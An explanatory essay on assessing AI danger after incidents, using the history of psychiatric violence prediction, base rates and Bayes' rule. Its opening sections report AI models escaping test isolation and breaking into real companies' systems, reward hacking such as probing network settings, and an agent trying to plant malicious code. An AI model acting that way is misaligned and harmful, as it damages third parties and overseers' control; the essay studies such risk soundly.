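# How to judge whether an AI system is dangerous after a troubling incident

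## What does it mean to call an AI system dangerous after an incident?

After an AI system does something alarming, its developer can leave it running, restrict its access, retrain it or withdraw it. A regulator may be able to force one of those choices, and a customer can stop using the product. All of them need to forecast how likely the system is to do serious harm in the future, and whether the measure they are considering would prevent it. Psychiatrists have made forecasts of this kind about people for some sixty years, mostly for courts and hospitals deciding whom to detain. Researchers have checked many of those forecasts against what the people went on to do, so the field has a measured record of its errors.

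For AI the question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. OpenAI was the first, on 21 July. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how its models worked around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions by its Claude models, and the company later found a fourth. Meta disclosed an intrusion on 5 August, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces to a configuration error, as at Anthropic. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, though Sabin (2026),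 in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised the companies as real. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of case, in which some AI agents it had deliberately given internet access targeted real people and organisations.

The first responses were emergency measures. OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the research model mainly responsible, and delayed its most advanced training runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs in its review. Such steps give developers time to decide what to do with the system afterwards.

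### The system and its parts

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and can work through many steps on its own. The AI system is the model together with the tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards it runs with. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitors that watch a run and raise an alarm.

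The wider unit matters because the cause of an incident can lie anywhere in it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors, such as training data and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, where the agent misreads information or chooses badly. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. Without that access, the same model could only have suggested the changes.

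Investigators work largely from the transcript, which records the model's inputs, written reasoning and actions during a run. The model writes this reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it acts or answers. The chain of thought can reveal a plan, but models do not write down everything that influences what they do. Anthropic's longer assessment of September 2026 treats it as a useful but imperfect tool.

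Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Graders cannot always tell a proper solution from a cheat, so training can reinforce cheating too. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns its score in an unintended way. OpenAI found rising rates of such behaviour, including searches for hidden files and probing of network settings, in a training run that fed into the model behind the Hugging Face breach. It thinks this may have contributed to what the model did later.

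Misalignment means acting against what developers or users intend. When investigators contrast it with a mistake, they mean that the system did so knowingly. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions Ezell and colleagues adopt, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm, and "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm. In practice, people use "incident" for both; AISI, for example, declared an incident although it found no resulting harm.

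### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do if it tries. Propensity is how readily it does a given thing in a given kind of situation. For example, most locksmiths are capable of burgling a house, but very few do.

The tests behind the 2026 incidents were capability tests. Anthropic runs them without the safeguards on its public products to measure what the underlying model can do, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters for the same reason. A successful intrusion shows that the system can break into a target of that kind. But it is evidence of propensity only in the setting where it happened, where the system was instructed to hack something, often on a very hard task, with its filters off. A failed attempt can also be evidence of propensity, even though the system wasn't capable enough to succeed. For example, one agent in the AISI tests tried to get malicious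 code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

Counting unsanctioned actions in a set of test runs does not establish how likely an AI system is to take them elsewhere. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, but it is not a measure of any one model's propensity, because the runs covered seven models and 17 of the 19 actions came from one of them. Some of the task prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI says that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

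Experts can therefore seem to disagree about the same events more than they do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell sees a more immediate danger in people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers kept taking routes their operators had not authorised, even though those developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Both could be right, because "dangerous" can describe what a system does when ordered to attack, which is Mitchell's point, or a tendency to exceed its authority, which is Hobbhahn's and might also show up on tasks unrelated to hacking.

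### A question that someone could answer

The question "Is it dangerous?" omits most of what a decision-maker needs to know. An answerable question specifies the harm, the setting, the period, the likelihood and the safeguards assumed. The American Psychiatric Association's *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* (2012) gives doctors similar advice. It says that the most useful assessments respond to questions that are "clear, specific and clinically focused", and that assessments covering a short period are less likely to become outdated as the person or the circumstances change.

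Take a company that sells a coding agent and has just learned that the agent broke into a stranger's server during a test. "Is the agent dangerous?" might become:

> What is the probability that the agent gains unauthorised access to at least one computer outside a customer's own network over the next 90 days, while customers use it for ordinary software work with internet access on and the developer's filters and live monitoring in place?

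Whether an AI system is dangerous depends on details such as its safeguards and where it is used. A developer deciding how tightly to guard a model's weights should assess the model without its safeguards, since a thief would remove them. A customer whose agent has no internet access probably faces a smaller risk.

The period needs particular care with software because customers can start any number of runs in 90 days. Suppose the agent breaks into an outside machine once in a million runs, and customers start two million runs in that time. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000, or about 86%. Both figures are accurate, one for a single run and the other for the 90 days.

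Published verdicts tend to specify only some of the five parts. Anthropic concluded in September that the misaligned behaviours in its incidents were "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its released products would add a layer of defence. Anthropic specified the behaviour, the setting and the safeguards, but not the period, and "unlikely" could mean one run in a hundred or one in a hundred million.

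### From dangerousness to risk

Psychiatry has faced a similar question about patients. In the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, the key term was "dangerousness". Statutes and court rulings made danger to others a main ground for holding psychiatric patients against their will, and in 1972 a federal court in Wisconsin, in *Lessard v. Schmidt*, made it the only one. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, recalls judges asking doctors, "Is this person dangerous? Yes or no?"

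Alexander Brooks complained in 1978 that legislatures and courts had left clinicians to define dangerousness, so each expert used a personal definition. A task force of the American Psychiatric Association had concluded in 1974 that dangerousness was a matter of legal judgment and social policy, not a medical diagnosis.

Steadman, Monahan and colleagues (1994), in *Designing a New Generation of Risk Assessment Research*, divided dangerousness into three parts: risk factors, the variables that help to predict violence; harm, the amount and type of violence; and risk, the likelihood that the harm will occur. Risk is then a probability that changes with time and context. Steadman later described this probability as a clinician's best judgment of how someone's history, present characteristics and future surroundings will combine, and "not a trait of the person". Researchers at the University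 of Pittsburgh had meanwhile begun to treat clinicians' conclusions as conditional, with one probability of violence if the patient stays sober and another if the patient does not.

Evidence from psychiatric patients fits the newer view of dangerousness. *How dangerousness evolves after court-ordered compulsory psychiatric admission* followed people whom courts had sent to hospital. At the start, 46.6% of them scored as a danger to others, and six months later 17.2% did. The decline did not always last, as 19 participants who showed no danger to themselves or others at six months showed it again at twelve. These figures cannot separate the effect of treatment from the passing of a crisis, but either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that dangerousness is a fixed trait.

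Some of what makes a person risky doesn't change, such as a long record of violence. The psychologists Douglas and Skeem account for this by distinguishing risk status from risk state, and *Dynamic relationship between multiple START assessments and violent incidents over time*, a study of repeated risk ratings, uses their terms. Risk status is how risky someone is compared with other people. Risk state is how risky that person is now, compared with others and with their own past. A single assessment may be enough to judge status, but judging state requires repeated assessments.

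Steadman was unsure how much the new vocabulary had achieved. Judges still had to decide whether to release a patient, and he could not tell whether their thinking had changed. He also thought researchers had not yet given frontline clinicians much they could use.

People who assess AI systems face the same choice between trait language and risk language. Trait words such as "rogue", "misaligned" and "safe" suggest that a model has the property wherever it runs. That is harder to defend for software than for people, since a developer can change the tools, permissions and filters in an afternoon and the model itself in the next update. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so a tendency that came from training may appear in all of them. Assessors who use risk language can list a stable tendency as one risk factor and also account for the setting, which trait language leaves out.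 *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* proposes the same shift from traits to risk for dogs that bite, with an expert rating a set list of factors instead of relying on intuition about "dangerousness".

### Scoring the predictions

Someone can check a prediction once it names a harm and a period. The standard method sorts cases by what the assessor predicted and what then happened. The figures below do this for the VRAG, a twelve-item instrument that uses a fixed formula to turn facts about a person into a risk score. They apply the accuracy given in the *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* to 1,000 people, of whom 100 will be violent.

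| | Later violent | Not violent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted violent | 73 | 333 | 406 |
| Predicted not violent | 27 | 567 | 594 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group to which the case belongs. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of the violent people whom the instrument picked out: 73 of 100, or 73%.
- Specificity is the share of the non-violent people whom it cleared: 567 of 900, or 63%.
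- A false positive is a case judged dangerous that would have done no harm. There are 333.
- Positive predictive value is the share of cases judged dangerous that do go on to cause harm: 73 of 406, or 18%.
- The area under the curve (AUC) applies to scores rather than yes-or-no calls. Pick one violent and one non-violent person at random; the AUC is the probability that the violent one has the higher score. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

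Positive predictive value depends, by Bayes' rule, on the base rate as well as on the instrument. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing instruments across different groups but is a poor guide to how many of the people flagged would have hurt anyone.

To draw up such a table for AI, an assessor first has to decide what counts as a case, such as a single run, a version of a model or a whole deployment. A monitor that flags individual runs produces enough cases in a day to be scored, while verdicts on whole models accumulate only a few at a time.

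A clinician who judges a patient to be at high risk has a duty to intervene, and if the treatment works, a correct warning is recorded as a false positive. Most studies of accuracy therefore follow patients who are already in hospital or have been discharged. Withdrawing an AI system after an incident creates a similar problem, because nobody finds out what the system would have done.

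## How well have psychiatrists predicted who would be violent?

Psychiatrists have the same gap in their evidence, because patients they call dangerous usually stay locked up. But American courts twice ruled that a state was holding such patients unlawfully. Hundreds of people whom psychiatrists had thought too dangerous for an ordinary hospital then left maximum security, and many later went home. Researchers tracked the patients from both cases for about four years, and their findings badly damaged psychiatry's reputation for predicting violence.

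### Patients whom courts released

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for an assault in 1958. In 1961 the state moved him to Dannemora, a prison-department hospital for convicts with mental illness, and kept him there after his sentence expired that December. Psychiatrists had said he was too dangerous for a civil hospital, which treated ordinary patients. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, because other people facing commitment could have a jury decide whether they were dangerous. The state then transferred 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals.

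According to the psychologist John Monahan in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* (1978), the civil hospitals prepared for violence by setting up secure wards and giving their staff judo lessons. These precautions turned out to be largely unnecessary.

For the follow-up described in Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973), the researchers obtained hospital records for all 967 patients and coded the files of 246 in detail, covering a random fifth of the men and all 47 women. They added criminal records from the hospitals and the state. Over four years, 20% of the patients had some record of assault, in hospital or outside it. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane. In the sample, 121 people spent time in the community, for an average of about two and a half years. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine. By Monahan's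 count, only one of the nine was convicted of a violent act.

So about four in five of these supposedly dangerous people had no recorded assault in four years. Steadman compared them with 359 other patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the two years before the ruling. Only 6% of that group had a recorded assault, so the psychiatrists may have had some idea of who was riskier. But the approved men were 58 on average, ten years older than the Baxstrom men, and they died at a much higher rate, so age and death could account for much of the difference.

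The Baxstrom patients were an unusual group for testing psychiatrists' predictions. They had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane, and many had presumably stopped being violent as they aged. Steadman was by then studying 540 men whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial on serious charges. Their average age was 30, and Steadman thought they were more typical of the people psychiatrists were then assessing.

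A second release followed in Pennsylvania in 1971, when 586 patients left a maximum-security hospital after a federal court, in *Dixon v. Pennsylvania*, found their commitments unconstitutional. Thornberry and Jacoby, in *The Criminally Insane* (1979), traced the patients through hospital and police records and interviewed them. Monahan reports their early results, in which 14% of 438 patients injured someone within four years. That is close to the Baxstrom result, though the state and the doctors were different.

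Neither release tested an explicit forecast, because the psychiatrists had advised against a transfer, often years earlier, without writing down a probability or a time period. A new law gave Steadman and a colleague, Joseph Cocozza, more explicit predictions to test. From September 1971, New York required two psychiatrists to tell the court whether each defendant who was unfit to stand trial on a serious charge was dangerous. The statute defined a dangerous defendant as one whose presence in a civil hospital would be dangerous to the safety of others, which Steadman called "quite a tautological definition". The psychiatrists rated 60% of the defendants dangerous and 40% not, and Cocozza and Steadman followed both groups for three years.

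The two groups had similar rates of violence. During their first stay in hospital, 42% of the "dangerous" defendants assaulted someone, against 36% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. After release, police arrested 14% of the "dangerous" group for a violent crime and 16% of the other group. Cocozza and Steadman concluded that neither psychiatrists nor anyone else could accurately predict dangerousness. One study of one state's defendants can't support so broad a conclusion, but the figures show little if any sign that these psychiatrists, working under this law, could predict violence. Their predictions mattered because judges in these cases agreed with them about 90% of the time.

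### One prediction in three

By 1978 Monahan had collected eight attempts to check predictions of violence. Besides the three above, they included three California studies of parolees and young offenders by Ernst Wenk and colleagues, a ten-year Massachusetts study by Harry Kozol and colleagues, and figures from Patuxent, a Maryland institution that held offenders for treatment. The table gives the results for six of them.

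| Study | Follow-up | Outcome counted | Rate among those judged dangerous | Rate among those judged safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baxstrom | 4 years | Recorded assault | 20% | No group in the same study |
| Dixon | 4 years | Injury to another person | 14% | No group in the same study |
| Cocozza and Steadman | 3 years | Arrest for violence | 14% | 16% |
| Kozol and colleagues | 5 years | Serious assault | 35% | 8% |
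| Patuxent | 3 years | Any new offence | 46% | 7% |
| Wenk and colleagues, second study | 1 year | Violent crime | 0.31% | 0.28% |

Kozol's team did the most work. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker independently examined each offender, using a full set of psychological tests and a complete case history. They were still wrong about two of every three people they called dangerous. The Wenk study in the table sorted more than 7,000 parolees by their case histories and psychiatric reports, and made 326 wrong identifications for each correct one. Across all eight studies, between 54% and 99% of the people predicted to be dangerous had no dangerous act on record.

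Monahan's 1981 monograph, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, is widely remembered for one sentence, which Mossman (2000) quotes in full in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*. Monahan wrote that psychiatrists and psychologists "are accurate in no more than one out of three predictions of violent behavior". The rest of the sentence limits the claim to the best research then available, to forecasts covering several years, and to people in institutions who had both a violent past and a psychiatric diagnosis.

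People who repeated the finding tended to leave out those limits. In 1993 the Supreme Court stated without qualification, in *Heller v. Doe*, that psychiatric predictions of violence by the mentally ill "are inaccurate". The original sentence also doesn't cover the people whom clinicians judged safe. Kozol's team examined 435 offenders, judged 386 of them not dangerous, and was right about 92% of those.

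Clinicians often predicted violence that did not happen, partly because serious violence is rare, which makes most such predictions wrong even when a test is good. Monahan lists other reasons. Clinicians got no feedback on the people they detained. If they released someone who then killed, the newspapers would report it, whereas keeping a harmless person in hospital had few consequences for them. Sometimes they had to call a patient dangerous to get the patient treated at all, and the American Psychiatric Association's *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* describes the same pressure after commitment laws narrowed. Clinicians also believed in warning signs that turned out not to predict violence, and Monahan counted mental illness itself among these.

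We shouldn't expect AI developers to err in the same direction, because they lose revenue when they withdraw a harmless model, whereas psychiatrists lost little themselves when they detained a harmless patient. But like the psychiatrists, developers don't find out whether a model they withdrew would have caused harm.

### Barefoot v. Estelle

In 1983 the Supreme Court considered these numbers in a death penalty case. Texas juries had to consider whether a convicted murderer would probably commit more violence and so remain a threat to society. At Thomas Barefoot's sentencing hearing, the prosecution called two psychiatrists who had never examined him. Each listened to a hypothetical case based on the evidence and testified that such a man would remain dangerous. Barefoot was sentenced to death.

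Barefoot's lawyers argued that psychiatrists, individually and as a group, were not competent to predict dangerousness. They also argued that, in any case, doctors who had not examined a defendant should not answer hypothetical questions about him. The American Psychiatric Association filed a brief on his side, and it is unusual for a profession to tell a court not to trust its own members' testimony.

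In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Barefoot. The majority reasoned that the law relies on predictions of behaviour all the time, so banning psychiatrists' predictions of violence would call the others into question. It added that the ordinary rules of evidence let the defence argue that the testimony was mistaken about Barefoot, and that such testimony was so unreliable in general that the jury should ignore it. Despite the American Psychiatric Association's view, the Court saw no convincing evidence that such testimony was "almost entirely unreliable", or that juries and the adversary system could not take account of its faults.

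Justice Blackmun dissented in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, and Justices Brennan and Marshall joined most of his opinion. He wrote that the majority was relying on cross-examination to justify admitting testimony that was "wrong two times out of three". He argued that this might be acceptable in a lawsuit over money, but not when a person's life was at stake.

Mossman points out that the majority and the dissent both relied on the same monograph by Monahan. The majority called him the leading thinker on the issue, and the dissent took its two-in-three figure from the monograph. Neither side had evidence on the kind of testimony the jury had heard. Monahan's studies mostly concerned people with a psychiatric diagnosis whom clinicians had held or examined at length. Nobody had measured how often psychiatrists are right about a stranger described in a hypothetical question, and there is no obvious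 reason why they should do better at that.

Excluding only testimony that is "almost entirely unreliable" also sets a very low standard, because testimony that is wrong two times in three can still be admitted. The majority's faith in the adversary system was questionable too. Steadman's 90% agreement rate came from judges in hearings about fitness for trial, so it is only indirect evidence about juries, but it doesn't suggest that courts heavily discount what psychiatrists tell them.

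### A partial recovery

The evidence that psychiatrists could predict violence improved in the 1990s, partly because researchers changed how they scored predictions. Douglas Mossman, a forensic psychiatrist, used the AUC instead of the share of predictions of violence that proved correct. Guessing scores 0.5 on the AUC, and the base rate of violence does not affect the score. *Dangerousness Decisions* (Mossman, 1995) cites a 1994 review of 44 studies of violence prediction.

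In 2000 Mossman calculated AUCs for the four early long-term studies where this was possible. Cocozza and Steadman's psychiatrists scored 0.48, no better than chance. A study by Steadman scored 0.58, not reliably better than chance. Kozol's team scored 0.76 and the Patuxent staff 0.82. The average was 0.67, so the same research that gave "one in three" also suggests that clinicians would rank a violent person above a non-violent one about two times in three.

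Most of the early studies behind this average recorded only a yes or a no for each person, so Mossman had to assume the shape of the rest of the curve to calculate the area under it. The four studies' results also vary so widely that the average may not describe any of them.

The Patuxent figure probably overstates how well the staff predicted violence. Patients released on the staff's recommendation went on to outpatient treatment under parole supervision, while courts freed the others against the staff's advice. Treatment and supervision could therefore explain some of the gap between 7% and 46%. Both rates also cover all new offences, violent or not.

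In Mossman's 1994 review, short-term predictions were hardly more accurate than long-term ones. The average AUC was 0.69 for predictions covering about a week, 0.72 for one to six months, and 0.67 for three to five years. These figures count against Monahan's suggestion, which many researchers came to accept, that clinicians might do better in emergencies, where they have to predict what a patient will do in the next few days. The *Resource Document* reaches a similar conclusion for periods longer than three months. It found no data on patients living in the community for the coming days or weeks, the period that matters most to a doctor in a clinic.

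A better test of clinicians came from a psychiatric emergency department in Pittsburgh. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, matched 357 patients whom clinicians thought likely to be violent with 357 similar patients who had not raised that concern. For six months the researchers interviewed the patients and people who knew them, and checked official records. They found that 53% of the patients who had worried the clinicians were violent, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians predicted violence better than chance for men but not for women.

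The clinicians were only modestly able to tell which patients would be violent. More than half of their predictions of violence were correct, compared with "one in three", but much of that increase comes from the high rate of violence in the whole group and from interviews that picked up incidents the police never heard about. More than a third of the patients they had not worried about were violent too.

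The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which Monahan and Steadman helped to lead, was larger. Its researchers recruited more than 1,000 patients leaving hospitals in three American cities and followed them for a year, interviewing each patient, and someone who knew the patient well, every ten weeks. They used the data to build the Classification of Violence Risk, software that sorts patients into risk groups. They then tested it on new patients. Going by the original data, 64% of the high-risk group should have been violent, but 35% were, on a strict definition of violence. The *Resource Document* gives the AUC for this second test as 0.63 or 0.70, depending on the outcome measure. A formula is usually more accurate on the people it was built from than on new people, which is a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure that nobody has repeated on new cases.

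Other tools have scored about the same. The *Resource Document* reports that the HCR-20, a list of 20 risk factors that guides a clinician's judgment, had an AUC of 0.72 for men and 0.77 for women, and that the VRAG had an AUC of 0.73 in one validation. It also reports that newer instruments perform about as well as older ones. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people. Among people assessed with tools designed for violence, 41% of those rated at moderate or high risk went on to offend violently, and 91% of those rated low risk did not. The researchers concluded that courts and hospitals should not detain or release people based on these scores alone.

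Ogonah and colleagues (2023), in *Violence Risk Assessment Instruments in Forensic Psychiatric Populations*, reviewed studies of patients who had come through the criminal courts. They too found moderate accuracy at best, and they judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

Predictions of violence are better than guessing, and at least some people's predictions have been since the 1970s. But the scores have stayed around 0.7 for a long time. Scores at that level are good enough to sort people into groups with different rates of violence, but not to say with any confidence what any one person will do.

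The *Resource Document* reports that criminologists have found little tendency for violent people to repeat the same kind of act. Even patients who offend after leaving maximum-security hospitals vary their offences about as much as other offenders do, so a first offence doesn't reliably show what to guard against. We don't know whether AI systems are more consistent, but an assessor shouldn't assume that the next incident will look like the last one.

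### What the records miss

Judging these predictions depends on knowing who was violent, and the early studies relied mainly on arrests. Monahan was well aware that arrests miss many violent crimes. In a survey of eight American cities, victims had reported 40 to 50% of violent crimes to the police. Police made an arrest in 27% of the robberies reported to them. If victims reported robberies at the same rate as violent crimes overall, about one robbery in eight would have led to an arrest.

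Police also sometimes took a violent person to hospital instead of arresting them. Among 98 released Baxstrom patients whose files the researchers reread, 14 had been violent. Seven of them were arrested for it, and the other seven went back to hospital. The MacArthur researchers measured the undercount on a larger scale. Official records alone showed that 4.5% of their patients committed violence within a year, but adding the interviews raised the figure to 27.5%.

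Some of the early "false positives" must therefore have been violent without anyone recording it. This weakens the claim that two-thirds of predictions were wrong, but it gives less support to the claim that psychiatrists could tell dangerous people from safe ones. Suppose arrest records missed half of the violent people in each group in Cocozza and Steadman's study. The true rates would then be 28% for the defendants rated dangerous and 32% for the rest. Most predictions of violence would still be wrong, and the psychiatrists would still have failed to identify the more dangerous defendants. Better records would change that second result only if arrests had missed far more violence in the "dangerous" group than in the other.

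The definition of violence affects measured accuracy as much as the records do. Monahan cites one attempt at prediction that was right 16% of the time when only crimes such as homicide, assault and rape counted as violence. The same forecasts were right 22.6% of the time when the researchers added kidnapping and other sex offences, and 53% of the time when they also added robbery, weapons offences and disturbing the peace.

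Clinicians and researchers could also mean different things by danger. In one federal case, *Overholser v. Russell*, writing bad cheques counted as dangerous. A psychiatrist who detains people because they are likely to write bad cheques could be right about all of them, but a researcher who looks only for assaults would score every case as a false positive. Monahan proposed agreeing on the definition of danger and the period the prediction covers before making the prediction. Similarly, an assessor of AI incidents who counts blocked attempts will get a very different score from one who counts only completed intrusions.

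### When the response hides the outcome

Researchers can use interviews to find violence that the police missed, but not violence that somebody prevented. They can observe what a patient does either with or without the doctors' intervention, but not both.

A little algebra shows how much this can hide. Let *p* be the share of a group that would be violent without any intervention, and *d* the share of those people whom the intervention stops. The rate that researchers observe is then:

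> observed rate = *p* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose doctors rate a group of patients as high risk and treat them, and 10% are later violent. Perhaps the treatment did nothing, and the doctors greatly exaggerated the danger. Or perhaps 40% would have been violent without treatment, in which case the doctors judged the danger well and prevented most of it. The observed rate is 10% either way. A comparable untreated group would help to tell the two cases apart, but more patients or a longer follow-up would not.

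The Baxstrom and Dixon rulings were valuable to researchers because the courts released people whom the doctors would have kept, for legal reasons unrelated to how any one patient was behaving. Researchers could hardly have arranged this themselves. In his 1981 monograph, Monahan made the same point about people whom the police bring in as dangerous after a violent act. He wrote that their rate of future violence will stay unknown unless someone is willing to turn some of them away and see what they do.

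Even the court-ordered releases were imperfect experiments, because the patients went first to civil hospitals, which could still treat them and decide when to let them out. About half of the Baxstrom patients were still in civil hospitals four years later, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), and 14% had died. If the hospitals had held back the most violent patients, the arrest figures for the rest would understate how violent the whole group was. Steadman found that patients with a record of assault left almost as often as those without one. But patients who came back to the hospital because of an assault, or with one on their record, were less likely to be released again.

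A developer that patches a model after an incident is in the same position as doctors who treat a high-risk patient. If three months pass without another intrusion, the patch may have worked. But the behaviour may also have been so rare that three months without one were likely even without the patch, or customers may have read about the incident and stopped giving the model risky tasks. Developers also tend to make several changes at once, such as a new filter, tighter permissions and further training, so even a clear improvement may be hard to attribute to any one of them. A developer that withdraws the model learns even less, because it has no further behaviour to observe.

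This also distorts the wider record, because customers use only the models that developers judged safe enough to release. Incidents can reveal which of those models developers wrongly cleared, but not how many of the models they held back would have done no harm. Psychiatrists have the same problem when they study only discharged patients.

AI developers have two advantages over psychiatrists. The first is that they can keep the original model. A hospital can't compare a treated patient with an untreated copy, but a developer that saves the old weights can give both versions of a model the same tasks in a sealed environment and compare the results. Those results are only as good as the imitation of real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one. Still, OpenAI kept this comparison possible by quarantining the weights of its research model instead of deleting them.

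The other advantage is the choice of safeguard. A filter can block a harmful action at the last moment and log the attempt, so developers can keep counting attempts after the fix, much as hospital staff can record a punch that a nurse blocked. Removing the tool altogether may be safer, but then the system can't make the attempt, and its record will look clean whether or not its propensity has changed.

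## Why do good tests give mostly false alarms when serious harm is rare?

In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) showed that even a test far more accurate than any psychiatrists have had would be wrong about nearly everyone it picked out.

In a hypothetical example, one person in a thousand will kill someone, and a test gives the right answer for 95% of future killers and 95% of everyone else. A government gives the test to 100,000 people, 100 of whom are future killers. The test correctly flags 95 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 people, which is 4,995. If the government locked up all 5,090 people flagged, fewer than 2% of them would ever have killed anyone.

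Criminal lawyers say it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer, but using the test, the government would confine more than fifty harmless people for each killer. Livermore and colleagues thought nobody could justify that. Testing only the mentally ill would not solve the problem. If killing were five times as common among people with paranoia, confining all of them would mean holding 199 harmless people for each killer, and confining only those who failed the test would still mean holding about ten.

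### Working out how many alarms are true

The same calculation works for any test applied to *N* cases, where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the sensitivity, and *f* is the share of harmless cases that the test wrongly flags (1 minus the specificity).

1. *Np* of them will do harm, and the test flags *Nps* of these.
2. *N*(1 − *p*) will do no harm, and the test flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of these.
3. The positive predictive value is the first group of flagged cases divided by all the flagged cases. *N* cancels out, which leaves Bayes' rule:

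> positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the imaginary killers, this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or 1.9%. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* applies the same formula to breast cancer screening. With a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, only about 9% of women with a positive mammogram have cancer. Most physicians do not know how to calculate this, according to the same paper, but counting people, as Livermore and colleagues did, makes it easier.

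Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends a simpler version that uses odds. The odds after a positive result are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *s*/*f*. For the imaginary test, the ratio is 95/5, or 19. The odds that a given person is a future killer therefore rise from 1 to 999 to 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. The positive result is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the person is still probably harmless. For half of the alarms to be true, the test would need a likelihood ratio of 999. With 95% sensitivity, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in a thousand.

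Livermore and colleagues credited the argument to Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, and to an earlier paper on suicide, Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*. Meehl and Rosen proposed that a useful test must produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone. The imaginary test falls far short of this standard, because it makes 5,000 mistakes, while calling all 100,000 people harmless would make only 100. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept when one kind of mistake can result in a murder. Meehl and Rosen also complained that psychologists almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a published test was useful.

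*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes a tendency to confuse the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. A dangerous system would probably produce alarming transcripts, but it does not follow that a system with an alarming transcript is probably dangerous.

### Caution and short time limits add false alarms

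Mossman used this arithmetic in 1995 to defend clinicians. His essay describes a hypothetical "Future Violence Test" that scores patients from 0 to 100 and separates violent from non-violent patients with an AUC of about 0.92. He assumed that 0.4% of patients in an emergency room would be violent over the next few days, and that the public would much rather detain a harmless patient than release a violent one. At the threshold that best fits that preference, the test catches 71% of the violent patients and clears 93% of the others, but still gives about 26 false alarms for each correct one.

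Mossman compared choosing a threshold to setting the dial on an airport metal detector. If 10% of 2,000 patients will be violent, a low threshold on his test gives 195 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, and misses five violent patients. A high threshold gives 100 correct alarms and only 46 false ones, but misses 100 violent patients. The test ranks patients equally well at either threshold. A high share of false alarms can therefore reflect the rarity of violence and a deliberate choice to be cautious, so "wrong two times out of three" is not by itself a fair measure of skill.

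Real tools give similar results. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* describes a five-item screening tool developed using data on 13,806 patients discharged from hospital. Only about 1% of the patients the tool flagged were convicted of violence within a year. Of the 2,359 patients it cleared, 2,353 had no such conviction, but this was mostly because convictions were rare. Calling every patient safe would have been right almost as often.

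Predicting over a shorter period produces more false alarms for each correct prediction. In a model of patients who have just left psychiatric hospital, *Suicide risk assessment* estimates about 77 false alarms per correct prediction of suicide over a year, but 4,600 or more over a single day. The ratio rises because far fewer of these patients die by suicide on any given day than over a year.

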